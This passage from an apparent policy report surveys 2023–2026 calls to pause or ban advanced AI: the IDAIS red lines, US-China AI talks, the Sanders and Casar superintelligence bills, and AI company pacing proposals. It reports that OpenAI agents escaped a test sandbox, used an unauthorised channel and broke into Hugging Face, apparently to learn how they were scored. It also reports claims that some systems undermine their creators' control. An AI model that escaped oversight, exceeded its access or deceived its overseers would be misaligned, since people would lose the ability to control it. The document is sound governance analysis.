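| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua and at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | – | – | Yes | Ditchley, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai, London |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Founding dean, Institute for AI Industry Research, Tsinghua | – | Yes | Yes | Ditchley, Beijing, Shanghai, London |
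| Zeng Yi | Professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Yes | Yes | – | Ditchley, Beijing, Venice |
| Xue Lan | Dean, Schwarzman College, Tsinghua | – | – | – | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Zhan Xianyuan | Assistant professor, Tsinghua | – | Yes | – | – |
| Zhang Peng | Chief executive, Zhipu | Apparently | – | Yes | Beijing |

The state press covered the 2025 Statement cautiously but favourably. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed excerpts, under the headline "Better slow than sorry", from an interview in which Zeng explained why safety should come first. The interviewer was a commentator at *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. The editor's note put the word "prohibition" in quotation marks and called it temporary, which makes the demand sound milder than it is, because FLI's proposed ban has no end date. China Daily also distanced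 itself from Zeng's position by adding that the views did not necessarily represent its own. Still, editors at a state newspaper would hardly have given the subject this much space if the Party had forbidden it.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have done more through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) than by signing FLI's documents. They convened the first dialogue with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in October 2023 at Ditchley Park near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. The scientists warned that only coordinated action could prevent "uncontrolled frontier AI development" from posing unacceptable risks, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

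A news report quoted in the forum post *Chinese scientists acknowledge xrisk* apparently describes the same statement. Its signatories wanted an international regulator, compulsory registration and auditing of advanced systems, and procedures for shutting a system down instantly. They also wanted developers to spend about 30% of their research budgets on safety. FLI had asked labs not to train their next systems, whereas a shutdown procedure stops a system after it has gone wrong.

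The second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced the best-known text. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five limits:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create others at least as capable, without explicit human approval and assistance.
- No AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
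- No AI system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

Three of these limit what a system is able to do, so a developer would break them by building a system with those abilities, even if it never misbehaved. This makes the statement stricter than a ban on harmful uses. The scientists would also require developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems would not cross the lines. They wanted governments to register the largest training runs immediately, and to keep companies out of global markets if their home country's rules failed an international audit.

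But a company that passed its tests could train a model of any size on any date. The signatories set no ceiling on compute and did not ask anyone to stop a training run already under way. They accepted "rigorous empirical evaluations" as an alternative to mathematical proof, which nobody can yet give for a frontier model. The line on self-improvement also has a large gap, because a laboratory can use AI to build its next model as long as its staff approve and help. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) pointed out a year later that the scientists had not settled what counts as meaningful human approval. Their co-authors included Zhan Xianyuan and researchers from Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

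Chinese companies were well represented in Beijing. Zhang Peng signed, as did Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* describes how, on the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI. The organisers reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". A press report excerpted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* described the officials' presence as tacit official endorsement. That seems too strong, since officials can praise a statement without committing their ministries to it.

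Chinese scientists came closer to endorsing a halt in a *Science* paper that May, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and the political scientist Gao Qiqi wrote it with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. They argued that governments must be ready to halt the development of exceptionally capable systems in response to worrying abilities, until adequate protections exist. Under this proposal, training would stop only if such abilities appeared, whereas FLI wanted labs to stop first and work out the safeguards during the pause.

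The dialogue in Venice in September 2024 was mostly about institutions. The scientists called AI safety a "global public good" and asked for international agreements on how to respond to an AI emergency and for research on how to verify claims by developers and states. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their own national authorities that the systems they "develop or deploy" would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. Because the requirement would cover development as well as release, an authority enforcing it could refuse to let a model be built. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic both signed the statement.

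In Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories, who now included Tegmark, addressed deception by AI systems. They wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". That comes close to crossing the fifth Beijing red line, though the word "consistently" in that red line leaves room to argue that it has not been crossed. The signatories asked for compulsory safety tests before and after release, red lines that an international body could verify, and research on systems designed to be safe from the start, but they did not ask anyone to stop development. Wei Kai, who also signed, is one of the signatories closest to the government. He heads the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry.

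The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Participants expected that within a year people with very few resources would have some of the cyberattack abilities previously limited to states. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints their statement in Chinese and English. They wrote that frontier systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They therefore called on governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

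This is the closest the dialogues have come to a pause, and it applies only to release. A company could keep training the model and using it internally during the delay. The delay would matter more for Chinese developers than for most American ones, because many Chinese developers publish their weights and the London statement singles out open-weight releases as irreversible. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) nevertheless reported the signing as an honour for the university.

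The later statements did not call for a halt if the Beijing red lines were crossed. By 2026 the scientists believed that AI could carry out attacks that had once taken specialists weeks, but they asked only for better testing, tighter access and stronger defences. They may have thought that officials would stop listening to them if they called for a halt.

### What the Chinese government has said

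Chinese officials have talked about losing control of AI since at least July 2023, when Zhang Jun, the ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that it must not become a "runaway wild horse". He wanted humanity to have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". This is the closest to a call for a pause among the official statements that MIRI collected, although Zhang was asking for the ability to stop AI rather than for a pause.

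The foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported talks within the UN on a new international institution to govern AI. At Davos in January 2025, vice-premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries". The ministry's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 called for "a widely recognized safety governance framework", and that month the premier, Li Qiang, asked for one "as soon as possible". In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping said that with AI advancing so fast, governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and he listed laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

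All these quotations come from MIRI's memo, and MIRI has an interest in finding them because its draft treaty can't work without China. It was looking for signs that Beijing would support a halt and would surely have quoted a minister who had proposed one, so its selection is good reason to think that no stronger statement exists. The quotations show support for international rules, under the UN where possible, and an equally firm commitment to developing the technology.

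Other governments also give development such weight. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reported that, in consultations before one of the international AI meetings of summer 2026, governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity to use AI first, while most other groups put safety first.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the country's counterpart to AI safety institutes elsewhere, also balances safety with development in its name. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its leading figures include Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who has signed several of the IDAIS statements. Carnegie found their claim to have the government's support credible, but the exact relationship is unclear.

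### The suspicion of containment

Beijing responded angrily to the best-known American call of 2026, Dario Amodei's first essay on pacing. Amodei wanted the industry to slow down and said this would require cooperation with China. He also warned that if China moved ahead, America and everyone else would be in "grave danger". Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

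The state-run *Global Times* replied the next day that the essay was "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and amounted to a Cold War playbook. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). A few days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of illicitly copying the abilities of Claude and GPT models by training on their answers. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

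Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society put the Chinese objection more calmly. She asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington wants it while restricting China's access to frontier computing power. Amodei could answer that American companies can slow down only if they have a secure lead. That may be true, but Beijing would then be helping to manage a race on terms that keep China in second place, so a Chinese official could accept everything in the essay about the dangers of AI and still reject the plan.

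Trump gave Beijing more reason for suspicion that weekend. He responded to the calls to slow down by saying much the same thing he later said at the United Nations, that "whoever wins AI, wins".

FLI's two documents are less open to the charge, because neither proposes restrictions aimed at China, and a ban on superintelligence would first hold back the American companies closest to building it. But if everyone stopped where they were, the American lead would remain. MIRI's draft treaty, which would give China a veto, does more than most American proposals to answer the charge, but it would leave existing chips with their owners, and American companies have far more of the best ones.

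Some Chinese scientists stayed in contact with American supporters of a halt. At the end of April 2026, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan joined Tegmark at a meeting on Capitol Hill chaired by Bernie Sanders (Tsinghua I-AIIG, 2026). Zeng said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe, which is almost exactly the 2025 Statement's argument. According to MIRI, Xue said that existing agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be, a criticism that doesn't imply support for a halt.

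### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments had begun arranging talks before Amodei's essay appeared. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Guo said that Trump and Xi had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "protocol", mainly to keep powerful models from "non-state actors". Officials discussed AI again during trade consultations in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive.

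When Xi met Trump in the United States later that week, the two sides agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with another round due by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. But China called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement, according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

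The American name is misleading to readers of the 2025 Statement. By then the Trump administration was using "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. An official dialogue on SI therefore need not concern machines that outperform all humans, and neither government said it would discuss prohibiting them.

Bessent said in a speech in November that the purpose was to let each side warn the other promptly about serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quoted him as expecting the two sides to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted human judgment to stay "firmly in command". The London signatories had asked for compulsory testing before release, among other things, but Bessent offered only to share testing practices.

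Even the incident channel needs a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He said a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, much as OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He argued that China has little reason to accept limits because it is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

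Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That would extend the 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so the claim rests on Bessent's word. On the same trip, Trump repeated that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

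### How much the signatures are worth

Supporters of a treaty can fairly say that the signatures refute the common claim that nobody in China shares American fears of losing control of AI. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin helped start the dialogues rather than simply attending as guests. They and their colleagues also have access to power. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and the scientists took their conclusions directly to senior officials in Beijing and Shanghai. By July 2026 Xi was speaking of loss of control in terms the scientists might have used. He may have been influenced by them or by the same news that alarmed others.

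On a sceptical reading, none of these people can stop a training run. The same few names recur across the documents, so five joint statements are much weaker evidence of broad support than they look. Governments also give up little by tolerating such statements. Beijing can let Yao sign a call for a prohibition, gain credit abroad for taking safety seriously, and leave its companies alone. Zhang Peng signed the Beijing red lines and both FLI documents, if the 2023 entry is his, and Zhipu kept releasing stronger models throughout.

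The sceptics are right about a pause. FLI wrote the only document in this record that has prominent Chinese signatories and would prohibit superintelligence outright, and no Chinese ministry has repeated its demand. The signatures are stronger evidence of China's intentions on smaller steps. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on testing before release and on warning each other about dangerous systems, and by late 2026 their governments were at least discussing both. A decision that required China to give something up would be better evidence, such as a regulator in Beijing holding back an open-weight model because it was too good at hacking.

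## The pause and prohibition bills in the US Congress

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop companies from building data centers used to train and run AI. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause the development of advanced AI and permanently prohibit superintelligence. Congress had passed neither bill by early December.

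### The data centre moratorium

Sanders introduced S. 4214 on 25 March and announced it with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders called the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". This overstates the bill's scope, because the moratorium applies to construction, and a company could still train models of any size in its existing data centres.

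The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) defines an AI data centre as any site used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", but doesn't quantify that phrase. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either racks that take 20 kilowatts or more each, or liquid cooling for individual components. Connected sites under common ownership count as one, so a developer couldn't fall outside the definition by dividing a campus into small halls.

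The power-and-cooling test doesn't mention AI, so a developer couldn't avoid it by calling a new building an ordinary cloud facility. But the test would also cover a liquid-cooled supercomputer that forecasts the weather. Twenty megawatts can power very roughly 13,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would require registration of any cluster of more than 16.

From the day the bill became law, nobody would be allowed to start or continue building or upgrading such a site, so half-finished projects would have to stop. The bill does not define "upgrading", which matters because a company allowed to replace old chips with new ones could keep increasing its compute without new construction.

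Even on the strict reading, the moratorium would leave a lot of compute in use. By MIRI's figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in just over a day, and xAI had already built one of that size. Developers would probably still slow down, because they have relied on much larger data centres for each new generation of models. But the companies with the biggest sites would keep them, while newcomers could not build any. Critics complained of much the same unfairness in 2023, but this time it would favour the leaders.

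**When it would end.** The moratorium has no expiry date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to check that they are safe and effective and do not threaten workers, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent AI from displacing them from their jobs and to spread the companies' wealth among the public;
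- any data centre that a company later builds or upgrades creates union jobs, gets no subsidy, does not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, and has the consent of the communities it affects.

One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. These conditions are hard to meet. Preventing job losses from AI may be harder than testing models, and the moratorium could continue even after Congress had made AI safe by any ordinary standard, because it had not agreed on construction wages. None of the conditions concerns superintelligence or how developers train models. They would bind Congress only politically, since a later majority could repeal the Act without meeting any of them.

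The bill's enforcement provisions are weak. The energy secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill contains no fines or prison terms. Quarterly public reports would cover owners' water use, emissions, noise, wages and finances. They would not have to include the number of chips or the training runs, the information an official trying to follow frontier development would most want.

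The export clause would require the commerce secretary to forbid exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without laws "comparable" to those that would end the moratorium. Sanders's office presented this as a way to stop a global race. It partly answers the objection that other countries would carry on, because American suppliers matter so much for advanced chips. But few if any countries make local consent, union labour and protection from automation conditions for data centres. Read literally, the clause would cut off Britain and Japan along with China. It would also give China another reason to make its own chips.

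### How the bill uses the earlier calls

The findings, the opening part of a bill that gives the sponsor's reasons for it, quote both of FLI's documents at length. Sanders quotes all four questions from the 2023 letter, then its request for a pause of at least six months and its fallback demand for a government moratorium. He also quotes in full the 2025 Statement's demand for a prohibition, including the conditions about scientific consensus and public support, and attributes it to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and "other technology leaders". He doesn't name the Statement or FLI.

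Sanders relied on their authority more than on their proposals, since S. 4214 would neither stop training nor ban superintelligence. Most of the first ten warnings he lists are about work, such as a forecast by Ford's chief executive that AI will eliminate half of American white-collar jobs. Of the ten, only Hinton gives a plain estimate of the risk of extinction, which he puts at 10% to 20%. Ocasio-Cortez spoke mainly about surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills.

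The findings also cite Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei as supporters of slowing down. Both had said they would slow down if other countries did the same, and Sanders includes that condition in each case. His moratorium would begin whether or not other countries slowed down.

S. 4214 went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation with Sanders as its only listed sponsor. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, had tried the year before to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, so the bill had little chance of a sympathetic hearing. But it appealed to a wider group than warnings about extinction usually do. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that Sanders and Steve Bannon had already united in opposing data centres.

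### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their next bill on 3 September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Sanders introduced the bill that day, but his office called it "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September.

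They presented it partly as a way to hold companies to their own promises. Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems became too dangerous to operate with existing safeguards. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders's office complained that none of them had done anything meaningful to back up these promises. Casar said that cutting-edge AI was "less regulated than the average food truck".

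The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal regulator was running and had written its rules. FLI's Statement would have allowed the superintelligence ban to be lifted with support from scientists and the public, but Sanders and Casar included no such condition in their summaries, so their ban would end only if Congress repealed it.

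### What counts as superintelligence

The sponsors changed their definition in the three weeks between announcing the bill and introducing it. The earlier wording is in Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The later wording is in their press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Under each definition, a system that met either of two tests would be illegal.

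| Document | Test of ability | Test of power |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September 2026 | Can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or someone could easily modify it to do so | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" |
| Press release, 23 September 2026 | "Exceeds" human performance "across most domains" | Can destroy or disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing the federal government" |
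| FLI's 2025 Statement, for comparison | Can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | None |

The September summary would have covered far more than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Its definition required AI only to match human abilities, so it included artificial general intelligence. Depending on which people the AI is compared with, the definition arguably covered models that companies were already selling, since these could write code, summarise contracts and solve mathematics problems at least as well as most adults. The phrase about easy modification would have extended it to models that needed only extra software to reach that level. Because the proposed regulator would supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", a strict official might have ordered OpenAI to delete ChatGPT's models.

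The press release uses narrower wording, under which a system has to outperform people rather than match them, and in most domains rather than many. Existing products could plausibly meet this definition, although there is no agreed list of domains to count. The definition still covers more than FLI's, since "most" domains is a lower bar than "essentially all" tasks. The sponsors also did not say whether "human" performance means that of an average adult or of the best specialist in each field, which could shift the ban's start by several years.

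The test of power also became narrower. By 23 September, the bill no longer used the word "undermine", which might have covered a chatbot that spread false stories about an election. The remaining test resembles the one in MIRI's treaty, which defines superintelligence by its ability to destroy humanity. It reflects the fears of the bill's supporters more closely than any comparison of exam scores would. But inspectors would have trouble applying it, because a developer can't safely and directly test whether a model is able to overthrow the government.

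Casar drew attention to another prohibition, on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill was aimed at recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

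This part may have the most immediate effect. The scientists who met in Shanghai in 2025 had already said that some systems could undermine their creators' attempts to control them, so a strict reading of "deceive humans" might cover models then in use. The regulator would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which suggests that a company could repair a model rather than destroy it. Engineers can train a model to refuse certain requests, but they have no dependable way to remove a skill completely. The effect would therefore depend largely on whether the regulator accepted a model that usually refused such requests.

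### The pause, the new department and the penalties

The pause on advanced AI would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had set up rules and a process for reviewing models. The sponsors' one-page summary does not define "advanced", though Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs from it.

A board of AI experts would advise the department, which would monitor frontier systems throughout their existence. Companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call. These controls, much like those PauseAI had proposed for an international agency, would give officials a chance to intervene before a dangerous model existed.

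The sponsors' account of how the pause would end includes no date. Creating a federal department takes at least months, and writing its rules could easily take another year or more. A president who disliked the law could delay the department by not nominating anyone to lead it, but the pause would then continue. AI companies, and any president who wants them to succeed, would therefore have a strong reason to get the department working quickly.

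Individuals who broke or tried to evade the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compared with the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explained as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, give up its charter and never do business again.

Such heavy penalties make the loose definitions a more serious problem. Someone building a nuclear weapon knows it, but an AI developer often can't tell what a model will be able to do until the training run ends. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair warning of what it forbids. The department could reduce this danger by approving plans in advance, if approval protected engineers whose models turned out to be more capable than expected.

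The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar cited Cold War arms agreements as his model. But those agreements took years to negotiate, and Congress can't make a president as unwilling as Trump negotiate in earnest.

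### Supporters and objections

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill in statements the sponsors gave to the Associated Press. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). He supported a ban "for the foreseeable future", which is slightly weaker than the bill's permanent ban.

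The bill's support in Congress came mainly from progressive Democrats, whose caucus Casar chairs. Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that they saw it as a top priority for Congress and possible presidential candidates. Other Democrats worried about AI wanted different measures. Ro Khanna of California wanted an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, a possible candidate for 2028, had released his own plan to regulate AI the day before.

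Earlier in September, a bipartisan group of ten House members had made a more modest request, asking House leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. They, too, cited the escapes of AI agents. Evidently, some lawmakers could see the incidents as a reason for urgent oversight without supporting a ban.

Trump objected that America should want the technology. The day before the bill came out, he told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", though he was using the word for AI in general. Republican leaders emphasized China more. Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry and elsewhere disliked the idea of a compulsory US pause before other countries had agreed to one.

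He replied that companies in no other industry set safety rules according to their own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against relying on voluntary promises for safety, but it doesn't address foreign competition. The sponsors address that in the section on treaties and export controls. Their answer would be more convincing if the pause depended on progress abroad, or if they had estimated how long export controls could hold Chinese companies back. MIRI thought a Chinese company would need only about six months to catch up if the United States halted alone, and a new department could hardly write its rules in that time.

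Such conditions also have a drawback, because each country could wait for the other to act first, roughly as the companies have done since 2023. A government that had already stopped its own developers would have something to offer in negotiations, and Beijing would find it harder to dismiss the proposal as containment. Whether stopping first is worth the risk depends on how dangerous the next few models are, so the dispute over the bill rests on the same disagreement that Dean Ball and Max Tegmark had over the Statement.

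Sanders dismissed the charge of alarmism, according to Common Dreams. He told reporters that it would be worse for a parent or grandparent to be "asleep at the wheel".

### The midterms and the plan for 2027

Sanders and Casar said in September that the bill should be a leading priority if Democrats won back Congress in November. That happened at least in part, as Sanders would have a Senate majority behind him in January, according to Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*.

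In late November Yassamin Ansari demanded that the outgoing Congress pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence before the end of the year. Republicans still controlled both houses and had struggled to agree even on much weaker rules, so her demand had almost no chance. On 1 December Sanders and Casar responded to Amodei's second essay by calling again for their own bill.

The next day Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor. The declaration granted no new powers because, as Gioino pointed out, only a president can declare a national emergency with legal effect. Before the speech, Curi (2026) described it in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* as part of a "political playbook" built around human survival and the ban.

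Sanders compared AI companies with a toy maker whose products injure children and a restaurant that makes its customers ill. Officials would shut the restaurant, he said, but Congress was letting companies develop, without the most basic safeguards, something that experts warned could "wipe out all of humanity". Because a restaurant can reopen once its kitchen is clean, the comparison is a better argument for inspection and licensing than for a permanent ban.

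Sanders also answered the charge of alarmism again, and this time conceded more. He said the experts' fears might be misplaced, but he would "rather be safe than sorry", as Giella (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. That rule is reasonable when caution does little harm. His opponents think it would do serious harm by delaying medicines or handing China a lead, but he spent more of his reply on their motives than on those objections. He argued that critics who call him alarmist are asking the public to trust the billionaires who own the companies, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

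Sanders told senators that the public was on his side, and voters had just approved nearly all of the local measures against data centres. In a Gallup poll that Giella cited, 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their own area. In a Politico poll closer to the subject of the ban, about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Neither poll measured support for his bill, and someone who opposes a nearby data centre because of its noise may have no opinion on superintelligence.

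He plans to reintroduce the bill in the Congress that begins in January 2027, because any bill Congress hasn't passed by then lapses. With a majority, his allies will control Senate committees and can hold hearings, call executives to testify and bring a bill to the floor. But a contested bill normally needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and many Democrats have not said they want a ban. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. Unless Trump or many Republicans change their minds, a prohibition is very unlikely to become federal law before his term ends in January 2029.

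## Calls from inside the AI companies in 2026

A federal ban is unlikely before 2029, but the companies could slow down sooner. At the start of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if others did the same. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and withdrew its 2023 promise to pause alone if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new promise was weaker, but the company was perhaps more likely to keep it.

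In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors, might raise the risk of people losing control. The company's engineers were already shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. It loosely modeled this idea on the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American. The leading labs would all have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down.

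Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* agreed with the warning but argued that Anthropic had understated how hard the technology would be to control.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the staff letter

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the break-in, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe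 da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test scored them. The AI companies' earlier warnings had mostly concerned future systems, but OpenAI had lost control of systems it was already running.

On 28 July, AI company staff published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei echoed the phrase in the title of his September essay. By August, Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* was describing a "pacing" debate whose biggest question was whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

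### Amodei's two essays

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and OpenAI made the same commitment on evaluators.

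By then, METR had been working inside Anthropic for a month. In November it reported that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. This is the best outside evidence for Amodei's concern, though the blogger at techtrenches.dev noted that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

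In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements:

- independently audited risk assessments;
- compulsory testing by government agencies or by outside bodies that they license;
- evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access";
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- power to block the training or release of models that pass set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

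The speed limit is the most original of these. Amodei noted that companies have used AI for years to make chips' calculations more efficient and to write code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. He proposed separating these cases with a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The wait would give people time to examine the model before it influenced the next one, while the company could continue research with older models.

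Anthropic would begin with a shorter version of its own. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei called this an experiment.

Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to gain time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents", according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

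### OpenAI's proposed limits

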